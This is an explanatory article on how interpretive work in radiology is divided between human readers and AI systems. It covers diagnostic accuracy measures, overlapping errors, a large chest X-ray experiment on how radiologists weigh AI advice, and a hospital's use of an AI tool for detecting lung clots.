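# Human experts and AI in diagnosis: how interpretive work is divided when the machine detects patterns as well or better

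## What an expert reader does and how the work can be divided with AI

In diagnostic imaging, specialist doctors called radiologists look for disease in pictures of the body, such as X-rays, CT and MRI scans, ultrasound images and mammograms (X-rays of the breast), and report what they find. Over the past decade, developers have trained neural networks, programs that learn patterns from many examples, to do part of this work. By early 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine. Some of these systems match or beat trained radiologists at spotting particular abnormalities. The number of radiologists is still growing, although the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton forecast in 2016 that computers would replace them within five years.

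### Four jobs in one reading

A reading is one examination of an image, by a person or a system, that ends in a finding or a report. For example, a radiologist examines a chest CT scan of someone with a cough and notices a small round spot in the right lung, which is detection. She then judges what the spot means for this patient. It is more worrying in a heavy smoker of 68 than in a healthy person of 30, and much less worrying if a scan from five years ago shows the same spot at the same size. She and the doctor who ordered the scan usually decide together whether to leave the spot alone, repeat the scan in a few months, or take a tissue sample, which carries its own risks. Her recommendation strongly influences that decision. Finally, she signs the report and is accountable if she called the spot a scar and it was a cancer.

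A radiologist who does all of this without a machine's opinion is a sole interpreter, the only kind for most of medicine's history. *Artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a 2018 review, mainly distinguished diagnosis and prediction from action and recommendation. It argued that machines would not replace radiologists because reading images is only part of their practice. Programs could not yet perform some of their other duties alone, such as explaining a diagnosis and taking account of a patient's values. Software has since begun to do some of this work, for instance by drafting reports. Separating the jobs is still useful because an AI system can take over one and leave the rest to the radiologist. Most published accuracy figures concern only detection.

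### Scoring a reader

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a reader correctly flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the reader correctly clears. To compute either, researchers need a separate way to determine who has the disease, called the reference standard. *STARD 2015*, a checklist for reporting accuracy studies (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), defines it as the best available method for doing so. It might be a biopsy, later follow-up or a panel of experts.

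Suppose 10,000 people have a scan and 100 of them have cancer. An expert with a sensitivity of 80% finds 80 of the cancers, and an AI with a sensitivity of 90% finds 90. Both have a specificity of 95%, so each also raises a false alarm for 5% of the 9,900 people without cancer, or 495 people.

Suppose that either reader can raise the alarm and that their errors are independent, meaning that a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more or less likely. The AI then misses 10% of the 20 cancers that the expert misses, so both miss only two. False alarms also increase, because both readers clear only 95% of 95% of the healthy people, or 90.25%, and the other 9.75% get a false alarm from at least one of them.

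| Who must raise the alarm | Cancers found, of 100 | False alarms, of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 80 | 495 |
| AI alone | 90 | 495 |
| Either one, errors independent | 98 | about 965 |
| Both together, errors independent | 72 | about 25 |
| Either one, errors overlapping as far as possible | 90 | 495 |

Compared with the AI alone, the either-one rule finds eight more cancers but produces about 470 more false alarms, nearly 60 for each extra cancer. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the disease and on what a false alarm leads to.

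How far an AI's result can be trusted also depends on how rare the disease is. Of the 585 people the AI flags, only 90 have cancer, about 15%. Of the 9,415 it clears, 10 have cancer, about one in 940. If 1,000 of the 10,000 had cancer, two-thirds of the same AI's alarms would be right, but one in 86 of the people it cleared would have cancer. In Orenstein's *Getting Along With AI* (2025), the radiologist Nina Kottler says that where disease is rare, an AI's all-clear deserves more trust than its alarm. This helps explain why proposals to let AI work alone so often start with normal scans. Rarity can also make a poor system look accurate, since a program that cleared all 10,000 people would be right about 99% of them.

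Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the cut-off someone chooses. Image-reading systems typically produce a score, and a case is flagged if its score is above the cut-off. Lowering the cut-off catches more cancers but also flags more healthy people. Van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, tested a commercial mammography system that scores suspicion from 0 to 100% and, on the vendor's advice, counted scores above 10% as suspicious.

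### Why two readers miss the same cancers

The figure of 98 cancers assumes that the expert and the AI miss cancers independently, but real readers don't, because some cancers are harder for anyone to see. Suppose 80 of the 100 cancers are plain and 20 are faint. The expert finds 72 of the plain ones and 8 of the faint ones, and the AI finds 76 and 14, so their totals are still 80 and 90. Even if their misses are independent within each group, both readers now miss about four cancers instead of two, and nearly all of those are faint.

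Systems developed independently can still make the same errors. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a 1986 experiment with 27 independently developed versions of a program. In a million tests each, the versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Training can add to the overlap between doctors' errors and AI's, because a language model that learns from medical text may absorb the habits of thought that mislead doctors. The same worry seems reasonable for an image reader that learns from radiologists' labels. Working together can also add to the overlap. In a trial the paper cites, when a language model answered after the clinician, its answer included every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when it answered first.

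It is not well known how much radiologists' and AI's errors overlap in imaging. Van Winkel and colleagues examined 26 breast cancers on which the AI and at least one radiologist had disagreed. The 15 that the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, against 21 mm for the 11 that a radiologist missed, so the two seem to fail on different things. But the selection left out any cancer that everyone missed. A small pilot from July 2026, *Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms*, used 30 mammograms. Most radiologists got six of them wrong and the AI did poorly on seven, with one in common. That is roughly the overlap expected by chance, though 30 images can't settle much. In *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024) tested two AI models on cancers missed under double reading,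 the usual European practice in which two radiologists read every mammogram. Amoei and colleagues, however, interpret that study as evidence of a partly shared blind spot.

They propose that before adopting a tool, each hospital use its own cases to measure how often the clinician and the model err on the same case. In their invented example, the clinician errs in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If the errors were independent, both would err in 0.71% of cases, but in the audit both err in 1.5%, about twice as many. A hospital might refuse any tool whose shared errors exceed 1.2 times the independent rate, but this test requires a very large sample. At these error rates, a pair whose errors were independent would pass in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Few hospitals could check that many cases against a reference standard, so most will be guessing how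 often the errors coincide.

A second reader can still be useful. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, gave Knowable Magazine the example of an AI that detects 95% of lung nodules when radiologists detect 90%. The radiologists would still catch some of the 5% that the AI missed, though how many is an open question.

### What "outperforms" can mean

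A claim that an AI outperforms radiologists is incomplete unless it specifies which radiologists, because a system can beat the average reader and lose to the best one in the department. The result also depends on the measure. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises an experiment with 227 radiologists in which the same AI beat 78% of them on how often a reader gives a diseased scan a higher score than a healthy one, and 90% on how close the stated probabilities were to the truth. A reader can rank scans well and still state probabilities that are consistently too high or too low.

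Most comparisons of AI with human readers use stored images, often with far more disease than is found in a clinic. In the archives that van Winkel and colleagues drew on, 14 to 30% of the examinations showed cancer, and radiologists flagged 43% on average in the sets where the team could count this directly. Both figures are far higher than in a screening programme. Bossuyt and colleagues warn that a test's sensitivity and specificity vary with the patients and with the tests those patients have already had. Of the 21 studies in *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review from November 2026, 18 used existing data, one was a randomised trial, and none measured whether patients fared better.

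The choice of reference standard can determine whether an AI or a human reader scores better. If a panel of radiologists defines the truth, an AI that detects a cancer the panel missed is marked as raising a false alarm, and no reader can score better than the panel. Using later outcomes avoids this but creates other problems. A one-year follow-up counts a slow cancer that surfaces in the third year as no cancer, and doctors mostly biopsy people whom somebody has flagged. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) sets out the minimum that a study of an AI test should disclose, so people reading the study can at least find out which reference standard it used.

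Psychologists were comparing experts with statistical formulas long before neural networks. In 1954 Paul Meehl found that formulas were seldom worse and often better than experts' informal predictions on questions such as whether a prisoner would break parole. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled later studies of health and behaviour and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas were clearly more accurate in 33 to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts were in 6 to 16%.

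Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that the way predictions are scored almost automatically favors statistical prediction over expert judgment. If people with identical recorded data must receive identical predictions, and the score is an average over everyone, then the best prediction for each group depends only on how often the outcome occurs in that group, which careful counting estimates well. Experts have an advantage when they know something relevant that the record leaves out. Meehl's own example was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has a broken leg this week. The argument also requires a short list of possible outcomes and machine-readable data. Detecting a nodule now meets both conditions fairly well, but deciding with a frightened patient whether to operate does not. Meehl never proposed to do without clinicians.

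### Three ways to divide the work, and a fourth

In a July 2025 editorial in the journal *Radiology*, Pranav Rajpurkar, who researches medical AI at Harvard, and the cardiologist Eric Topol of Scripps Research argued against showing the radiologist the AI's opinion and letting her combine it with her own. They cited the finding that such advice often fails to help, and blamed two opposite mistakes: giving the machine's output too little weight (automation neglect) and giving it too much (automation bias). In the Radiological Society of North America's release *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), Rajpurkar said, "Radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves."

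*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, a theoretical paper from November 2026, gives the argument some support. It models a person who treats the AI's output as entirely new evidence, although part of it repeats what she has already seen. Because she counts the shared part twice, a weak AI can make her less accurate than she was alone. As the overlap grows, the pair needs a more capable AI to beat the person alone, and a less capable AI is enough to beat the pair by itself. The pair therefore outperforms both the person and the AI over a narrower range of AI ability.

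Rajpurkar and Topol proposed separating the roles instead, in one of three ways. In the AI-first model, the AI handles the initial work, such as gathering the relevant history from the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the scan. In the doctor-first model, the radiologist interprets the scan, and the AI then drafts the report or suggests follow-up. In the case allocation model, a rule assigns each case to the AI, the radiologist or both. Carey reports in *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework* that Rajpurkar and Topol favoured case allocation and saw three forms of it: the AI rules out normal scans, the estimated risk determines who reads the scan, or the complexity of the case does. A hospital could also switch between models. In one of their examples, a trauma centre works AI-first on overnight chest X-rays and doctor-first when teaching trainees.

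Allocation reduces the expert's workload but can miss more cancers, as the worked example shows. If the AI clears the scans it judges normal and passes on only the suspicious ones, the expert reads 585 scans instead of 10,000. But both must flag a cancer for it to be found. If the expert reads as before and the errors are independent, the pair find 72 cancers, fewer than either would alone. A hospital can reduce this loss by lowering the AI's cut-off, so that it clears only scans that are almost certainly normal. The expert may well also read more alertly knowing that the scans are suspicious, but no radiologist sees the cancers that the AI wrongly clears.

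Langlotz, by contrast, tells Orenstein that the disappointing results show a need to train clinicians to use AI well. Rajpurkar, who co-founded a company that sells radiology AI, concedes in the same article that the evidence on these biases comes from narrow tools, and that systems which check a whole scan for many conditions might produce different results. A good delegation rule also requires knowing where each reader fails, which few hospitals have measured.

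The editorial rejected both complete automation and full blending. Autonomous reading, in which the AI's result takes effect without a clinician reading that image, is at the far end of the range. It can cover a whole service or only part of the work, such as scans that are almost certainly normal, where Langlotz thinks it may sometimes be the best arrangement. The software then does the detecting, and much of the judging and deciding happens in advance, when someone picks the cut-off and writes the rule for what follows an alarm. A program can't be accountable for the result, so the manufacturer, the hospital or a steward must be. A steward is an expert whose main work is to set the terms on which the AI reads, check its results, handle the exceptions and answer for its use. Amoei and colleagues would strengthen that role by giving named people the power to pause the tool and the duty to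 order a new audit whenever the vendor materially changes it.

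## An experiment with 227 radiologists given AI advice on chest X-rays

Before Rajpurkar and Topol proposed separate roles for radiologists and AI, Rajpurkar had helped run a large experiment on how radiologists use AI advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without the AI's output. As mentioned earlier, the AI ranked scans better than 78% of the radiologists, but its advice didn't make them more accurate on average. The experiment helps explain why, because the team recorded each radiologist's probabilities as well as her decisions and could compare them with what someone making the best use of the advice would have reported.

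### The set-up

The X-rays came from 324 past patients of Stanford's health system, none of whom had an earlier chest X-ray on file. The AI was CheXpert, which a Stanford group published in 2019 after training it on 224,316 X-rays from 65,240 patients. It gives the probability that each finding on a list is present. It uses only the image, while a radiologist usually also has some clinical history, such as the referring doctor's note, the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. For example, a white patch in the lung is probably pus from pneumonia if the patient has a persistent cough, but without the cough it could well be blood, and cancer becomes more likely.

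Each radiologist worked under four conditions: the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the clinical history, and with both. For each finding, they used a slider to give their own probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings. Airspace opacity is a white area where the air-filled lung should look dark, and cardiomediastinal abnormality is a problem with the outline of the heart or the structures around it.

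Radiologists differ widely in skill and are expensive to hire, so comparing a group that gets advice with a group that doesn't would take a very large sample. The team compared each radiologist with herself instead. It did this in three ways, because each has a weakness:

- 159 radiologists read 60 X-rays each, 15 per condition, and never saw the same one twice. Memory can't distort the result, but nobody reads the same X-ray both with and without advice.
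- 33 radiologists at the VinMec hospitals in Vietnam read 60 X-rays under all four conditions, in four sessions at least two weeks apart. This gives a direct comparison, provided that they had forgotten the AI's earlier output.
- 35 radiologists read 50 X-rays without the AI and then the same 50 with it. No earlier advice could leak into the unaided readings, but the effect of advice mixes with the effect of a second look.

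The effect of advice on accuracy didn't differ detectably between the three groups. Before starting, participants saw figures on the AI's performance and 50 example X-rays with its output, and had to answer comprehension questions correctly. About 60% had used AI tools in radiology before.

Accuracy in this experiment means agreement with a panel of five chest radiologists at Mount Sinai in New York, each with at least ten years' experience. They read every X-ray together with the clinical history. The researchers averaged their probabilities for each finding and counted it as present if the average was above 50%. No more definitive standard was available for most findings. For example, only imaging, chest surgery or an autopsy can establish that a heart is enlarged.

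### Advice that moved the radiologists without improving them

With the X-ray alone, the radiologists gave probabilities that differed from the AI's by 21 percentage points on average. Seeing the AI's output narrowed that gap by about 18%, but it didn't bring them closer to the panel's verdict. Their distance from the verdict averaged about 23 points without advice and was 0.3 points larger with it, a difference well within chance. Readings took about 4% longer with advice. Some participants could earn a $120 bonus for accuracy, but this made no detectable difference.

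Clinical history did help, though only by a little under one point, or 4% of the average error. Agarwal and colleagues take this as evidence that radiologists hold useful information that the AI lacks. But the panel had the histories too, so radiologists who saw them may have agreed with the panel more without being more accurate. The team's own checks suggest this. History reduced the error by 1.4 points when radiologists were scored against fellow participants who had seen the histories, but not at all when they were scored against participants who had seen only the X-rays. Perhaps judges with more information are just more accurate, but the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

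Better evidence that the radiologists had something to add comes from a statistical formula the team fitted to combine a radiologist's unaided estimate with the AI's score. The formula ranked an X-ray with the finding above one without it 88% of the time, compared with 85% for the AI alone. The estimate and the score together therefore contained more information than the score alone, but radiologists who had both failed to use the extra information.

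The AI's advice made little difference on average because gains in some cases offset losses in others. When the AI gave a probability below 20%, its advice brought the radiologists' assessments closer to the panel's. When it gave a probability of roughly 20 to 60%, its advice moved their assessments further away and led to more wrong decisions about follow-up. The finding that confident advice helps applies only when the AI is confident that disease is absent. Very few X-rays scored above 80%, so it isn't clear what happens when the AI is nearly certain that disease is present.

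The team also sorted X-rays by the radiologist's own unaided estimate. Advice helped radiologists who had been unsure and hurt those who had been confident that a finding was absent. This result deserves less weight than the one from sorting by the AI's score, because here the team used the same unaided reading both to sort the cases and as the baseline. Some of the pattern would probably appear even if radiologists read the X-rays twice without advice, since unusually good and unusually bad readings tend not to repeat.

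According to the simplest theory of advice, someone who knows exactly how much a piece of information is worth can't do worse on average for having it, because she can always ignore it. Since the AI advice did some harm, the radiologists must have been misusing it somehow.

### Too little weight on the AI

To find out how, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reader who follows Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The rule is simplest when probabilities are expressed as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 30% means odds of 3 to 7, so its log-odds are ln(3/7), or −0.85. A probability of 50% has log-odds of zero, and higher probabilities have positive log-odds.

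Evidence can go on the same scale. If the AI gives a certain score 7.4 times as often to X-rays with the finding as to X-rays without it, the logarithm of 7.4, which is 2, measures how strongly that score favours the finding. This number is called the log-likelihood ratio. For independent pieces of evidence, the ideal reader just adds the numbers up. The team let real radiologists depart from this by giving each part a weight, an approach the economist David Grether introduced in 1980:

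reported log-odds = *b* × (the AI's evidence) + *d* × (the radiologist's own log-odds)

The ideal reader has *b* and *d* both equal to 1. A radiologist shows automation bias if *b* is larger than *d* and automation neglect if it is smaller. The team estimated *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88 from the 68 radiologists who had read the same X-rays with and without advice. On average, the radiologists gave their own opinion most of its ideal weight and the AI's evidence about a quarter.

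Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a finding at 30%, which is a log odds of −0.85, and the AI's score is independent of her opinion and has a log-likelihood ratio of 2. The ideal reader adds the two numbers and gets 1.15, a probability of about 76%. The radiologist with the estimated weights gets 0.26 × 2 + 0.88 × (−0.85), or about −0.23, and reports about 44%, so she still thinks the finding is more likely absent than present.

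Giving the AI too little weight wastes good advice, but it can't explain why the advice did harm. Consider a radiologist whose only fault is underweighting the AI. Its evidence always moves her judgment in the right direction, but not far enough. If that small move is enough to change her decision, the full move would have changed it too. So whenever she changes her mind, she makes the decision that an ideal reader would make with the same information. She benefits less than she could, but the advice doesn't make her decisions worse. Overreacting to the AI could do harm, because a reader could change her decision when she shouldn't, but the estimates indicate that radiologists underreact.

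(The proof needs *d* to be exactly 1. At 0.88 a radiologist also pulls her own estimate slightly towards 50%, which can occasionally cost her a correct decision. Agarwal and colleagues treat 0.88 as close enough.)

### Counting the same evidence twice

The harm comes from the double counting described earlier. The radiologists treated the AI's score as entirely new evidence, although it came from the X-ray they had just read. In effect, they weighed the score as if they hadn't seen the X-ray, when they should have considered only what it added to their own reading.

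The two answers can even point in opposite directions. Suppose a radiologist notices a hazy patch and puts the chance of a finding at 40%, and the AI then gives a middling score. Across all X-rays, such a score is twice as common when the finding is present as when it is absent, so it is mild evidence for the finding. But among X-rays with a patch like this one, the AI usually gives a high score if the finding is present, and a middling score is only half as common with the finding as without it. Since the radiologist has seen the patch, she should lower her estimate from 40% to 25%. If she takes the score at face value and applies the estimated weights, she raises it to about 46%.

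Because she updates in the wrong direction, giving the AI little weight makes her error smaller but doesn't eliminate it. The numbers in this example are invented, but they follow a pattern in the real data. When the AI gave probabilities between 20% and 60%, the radiologists reported higher probabilities with its advice than without it, while the ideal reader would have reported lower ones.

Agarwal and colleagues then sorted the readings by how the AI's evidence, taken at face value, compared with what it added to the radiologist's own reading.

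| The AI's evidence at face value | Share of readings | Change in average error with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too strong | 25.1% | 9.5 points lower |
| Right direction, too strong | 52.4% | 3.2 points higher |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | 4.2 points higher |

The average of the three rows, weighted by their shares, is an increase of about 0.2 points, which matches the near-zero average effect. The ideal reader would have cut the error by 8.5 points on the readings in the last row.

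The evidence for double counting looks stronger than the evidence that radiologists greatly prefer their own opinion. The double-counting model fitted the data much better than two models in which radiologists allow for the overlap, with a misfit score of 3 against 29 and 32, and only it reproduced the harm from middling scores. However, the team hadn't registered this part of the analysis in advance, and the size of the automation neglect depends on how one treats the radiologists' stated probabilities. When the team first corrected the radiologists' unaided estimates for over- and underconfidence, the weights were nearly equal, at 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the radiologist. The double-counting model still fitted best by a wide margin after this correction.

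The experiment also doesn't settle whether radiologists reason badly or reason well from a mistaken idea of how the AI works. Their training covered the AI's accuracy and the fact that it used only the image, but accuracy figures don't show how far the AI's errors overlap with their own. The distinction matters for any remedy, since better information would fix a mistaken idea more easily than a habit of reasoning badly.

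### A rule for who reads which X-ray

If AI advice helps on some X-rays and harms on others, a hospital can get better results by showing it selectively. Agarwal and colleagues devised a delegation rule that uses the AI's score to send each case to the AI alone, to a radiologist alone, or to a radiologist who sees the AI's output. Each case goes to the option with the smallest combined loss from errors and time.

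Let *m* be the cost in dollars of missing a finding. Let *V* be the average number of errors per case at a given AI score, counted in missed findings. A false alarm counts as about half a miss, because that is the trade-off implied by the median participant's own decisions about follow-up. A radiologist costs about $10 per patient, roughly what the team paid, and the AI's output is free. The three options then cost:

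- AI alone: *m* × *V* for the AI
- radiologist alone: *m* × *V* for the unaided radiologist, plus $10
- radiologist with advice: *m* × *V* for the advised radiologist, plus $10

Suppose that at some middling score the AI makes 0.14 errors per case, an unaided radiologist 0.10 and an advised one 0.12. The unaided radiologist makes 0.04 fewer errors per case than the AI, so she is worth her $10 if a missed finding costs more than $250. Below that, the AI should decide. The case should never go to the advised radiologist, because she costs the same as the unaided one and makes more errors. Advice could only reduce an ideal reader's errors, so there would never be a reason to hide it from her.

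The team made this comparison at every score, using the error rates from the experiment. For airspace opacity, the AI decides almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. More cases go to radiologists as the cost of a miss rises, but even when it is very high they take part in only 51%, and in most of those they work without the AI's output. Cases with low scores go to the AI alone, even though its advice helped radiologists there, because the AI was more accurate than the radiologists it advised. A missed pneumonia surely costs much more than $100, so the division in which radiologists handle about half the cases seems the relevant one.

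The version of the rule that minimises errors also saves about $4.90 of radiologist time per patient, about half the fee, compared with having a radiologist read every case unaided. The alternative is to improve how radiologists use the AI's output. If they combined it correctly with their own reading, the same calculation would assign far more cases to a radiologist with AI advice. The argument for separate roles therefore depends on how radiologists use advice at present, and training that fixed the double counting would weaken it.

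### What the rule depends on

The rule comes from a calculation on the experiment's data. The team didn't test it on radiologists, who might read differently if they knew they were getting only the cases that were hard for the AI.

The calculation also treats each finding separately. That suits a doctor who only wants to know whether a patient has pneumonia, but most X-rays are checked for many findings. If the rule assigns the lung fields to the AI and the heart outline to a radiologist, the radiologist still has to open the X-ray, and most of the time saved is lost. I expect the share of patients who need no radiologist to be well below the share of single findings that need none.

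The AI dates from 2019, and it gave the radiologists only probabilities, without marking anything on the image. It beat 89% of the radiologists at spotting a partly collapsed lung (atelectasis), but only 43% at spotting air around the lung (pneumothorax) and 42% at spotting fluid in it (oedema). A newer system would presumably be assigned a larger share of the cases. Radiologists might also trust it more, with effects that are hard to guess on how they weigh its advice against their own judgment. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether their result carries over to generative AI, which can do much more than estimate the probability of a finding.

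The results depend mostly on whose judgment sets the standard. The AI beat 78% of the radiologists when the team scored everyone against the five Mount Sinai specialists, but only 43% when the standard was the pooled opinion of the other participants who had the clinical history. On the X-rays where the specialists' verdict was clear-cut, it beat 61%. The full specialist panel may well be the best of these standards, but an AI that is better than three-quarters of radiologists calls for a quite different division of labour from one that is slightly worse than the typical radiologist. The effect of the AI's advice also varies with the standard, from a 0.6-point reduction in error to a 1.9-point increase, and no standard shows a large benefit.

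Finally, the participants had little time to get used to the AI and no feedback on when it had been right. In a hospital system that added AI advice to scans for lung clots, radiologists came to agree with the AI more often as they used it.

### Who gains from advice

The average effect of the advice was near zero, but 48% of the radiologists did better with it than without it. A hospital that could identify these radiologists in advance could show the AI's output only to them. An earlier analysis of 140 of the participants, by Feiyang Yu and colleagues in 2024, found no dependable way to identify them. Neither experience nor unaided accuracy consistently predicted who would benefit.

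Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalyzed the data from all 227 radiologists and added calibration, a trait that Yu's team had not considered. Calibration here means how well a radiologist's confidence matches her accuracy, so someone who is 90% confident on average and right 90% of the time is well calibrated. Martin scored yes-or-no answers on all 15 findings for which the AI gave a probability. By that measure, AI advice raised average accuracy slightly, from 90.1% to 90.6%.

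Less accurate radiologists gained more from the AI advice, and so did better-calibrated ones. Being one standard deviation less accurate was associated with an extra gain of 0.7 percentage points among equally calibrated radiologists, and being one standard deviation better calibrated with an extra 0.5 points among equally accurate ones. This makes sense because a weaker reader has more errors to correct, but she can only correct them if she has some idea of when she is likely to be wrong. Without calibration in the analysis, the link between accuracy and gain was half as large and just missed statistical significance.

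Together, these figures imply that a less accurate but well-calibrated radiologist could expect a gain of about 1.7 points, and an accurate but poorly calibrated one a small loss. That difference matters when the average error rate is about 10%. But the calibration result is not statistically significant among the Vietnamese radiologists alone, or when Martin uses a finer measure that compares confidence with accuracy at ten levels. These are also associations, so they don't show that teaching radiologists to judge their own accuracy better would make advice more useful to them, though this could be tested fairly cheaply.

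### Other experiments on experts with advice

The chest X-ray result fits a wider pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled experiments from many fields that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Across 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, according to MIT Sloan, the combination did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combinations were most likely to succeed where people alone were better than the AI, and in creating content. They often fell short on decision tasks, which include diagnosis, according to an MIT Sloan press release (2024). The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, according to the abstract reprinted by The Living Library, so they are weak evidence about current systems.

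Radiologists can become more accurate with an AI's help and still do "worse than the better of the two", if the AI alone would have been even more accurate. This happened in two experiments with MRI scans.

In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, by Chen, Liu and colleagues, eight radiologists looked for significant prostate cancer in 75 patients whose biopsy results were known. They gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer with the suspicious area marked, and then gave a final diagnosis. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments*, by Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues (2025), 11 London consultants had an especially hard task. Doctors often inject a contrast agent that makes some brain tumours light up on MRI, and the consultants had to predict from scans taken before the injection whether a tumour would light up. Each read 100 cases, first alone and then, within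 the same week, with the AI's prediction. This experiment measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity.

| | Radiologists alone | Radiologists with the AI's output | AI alone | AI given the radiologist's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer, accuracy | 0.632 | 0.662 | 0.693 | not tested |
| Brain tumours, balanced accuracy | 0.698 | 0.743 | 0.824 | 0.841 |

In the prostate and brain experiments, advice helped the radiologists, but they still performed worse than the AI. Automation neglect without much double counting would produce this pattern, because radiologists would adjust their judgments in the right direction but not far enough. It is less clear why the chest radiologists gained nothing. The prostate and brain AIs showed the location of their findings, which may be easier to check against the image than a probability alone. Radiologists in both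 of those experiments also saw every case unaided first, so a second look could account for some of the gain. But 35 of the chest radiologists worked in that order too, and they didn't improve detectably.

After at least a month, Chen and colleagues showed each radiologist her accuracy alone, the AI's accuracy, and her accuracy with its help. The radiologists then read 100 cases with the AI's answer in view from the start. They followed the AI more often, but their performance on the 50 cases they had already seen in the first round was practically unchanged. Over all 100 cases, they were right 69.6% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the AI alone. A radiologist who knows that the AI is better on average evidently still can't tell when to defer to it if they disagree. A majority vote among the advised radiologists, however, could beat the AI alone. Having eight radiologists read each scan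 is impractical, but the result suggests that they had knowledge the AI lacked and that individual errors were obscuring it.

For the last column of the table, Ruffle and colleagues reversed the usual arrangement. Where the AI was uncertain, a formula combined its output with the radiologist's unaided answer and stated confidence. They tuned the formula on some cases and tested it on others. This was the most accurate of the four arrangements. Nearly all of the gain came from fewer false alarms, as specificity rose from 0.727 to 0.779 while sensitivity fell from 0.920 to 0.910. The improvement over the AI alone is small compared with the uncertainty in either figure, so the experiment needs repeating with more than 11 radiologists. Still, the result agrees with the chest X-ray data, where a formula combining the two opinions also did better than the AI alone. A formula fitted to past cases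 automatically allows for the overlap between the AI's reading and the radiologist's, which the chest radiologists failed to do.

The brain-tumour and chest X-ray experiments differ on who benefits from AI. In the brain-tumour experiment, more experienced consultants were more accurate with the AI's help, but experience made no significant difference without it. Ruffle and colleagues suggest that experience matters for hard, specialised tasks but not for routine chest X-rays. The brain-tumour experiment had only 11 participants, so its result could also be due to chance.

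*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) extends the delegation rule to cover whether to ask the expert, which parts of the AI's output to show her, and how to combine her answer with the AI's. The method learns from past cases how experts respond to each kind of display, and a hospital can later change the value it places on a specialist's time without retraining the system. In tests that included real interactions between radiologists and AI, the method matched or outperformed the alternatives. The paper also cites a 2022 experiment in which people did better when they were told that the AI had passed a case to them but weren't shown its prediction. The chest X-ray rule recommends something similar for middling scores.

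Agarwal and colleagues left systems that use a formula to combine a radiologist's answer with the AI's score out of their main analysis, because radiologists might strategically change how they answer. For instance, a radiologist who thinks the formula gives her too little weight could start reporting 95% when she means 70%. Her 95% would then no longer mean what it meant in the data used to fit the formula.

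## A hospital system that added AI advice to scans for lung clots

Unlike the participants in the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists who use an AI tool at work have years to get used to it and sometimes find out how a case ended. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, tracked 389 radiologists at a large US academic health system who read 117,063 scans for lung clots between 2012 and 2024. The system's eight sites switched on an AI tool at different times between August 2019 and July 2022. Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged in the first year and 12% in the second. Either they had learned that the tool was good or they had started checking it less carefully, and it is hard to tell which.

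### What the radiologist sees

A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot, usually from a vein in the leg or pelvis, that blocks an artery in the lungs. It kills more than 30% of untreated patients and fewer than 10% of treated ones. When doctors suspect one, they inject a dye that makes blood vessels look white on a CT scan. The radiologist then searches hundreds of cross-sections for dark gaps where a clot blocks the dye. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues included only scans that doctors had ordered to look for a clot, and radiologists found one in about 10% of them.

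The AI is a neural network trained on more than 15,000 such scans, and its output is yes or no. If it detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and shows a bright orange alert. The alert previews the most informative slice, with a heat map over the suspicious region, and the radiologist can open the full scan from there. If the AI detects nothing, the scan keeps its place in the queue and gets a grey marker.

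Moving scans up the queue seldom made a difference. In 99.7% of cases, the typical radiologist had opened the scan before the alert arrived, so the AI mostly served as a second opinion during the reading.

### How often radiologists override the AI

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues had both a radiologist's diagnosis and an AI result for 53,880 scans.

| | Radiologist finds a clot | Radiologist finds none |
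|---|---|---|
| AI flags a clot | 8.9% | 1.7% |
| AI finds none | 1.6% | 87.8% |

The average radiologist agreed with 97% of the AI's negative results and 84% of its positive ones. The percentages differ mainly because the AI clears about eight times as many scans as it flags, rather than because radiologists trust its negative results much more. They overrode about as many negative results as positive ones.

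Radiologists also have some reason to be warier of the AI's alarms. In *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection*, a 2026 test at three centres, 36 of the AI's 43 errors were false alarms, while 17 of the radiologists' 29 errors were missed clots. The radiologists and the AI together made only seven errors, as one would hope when their mistakes tend to differ.

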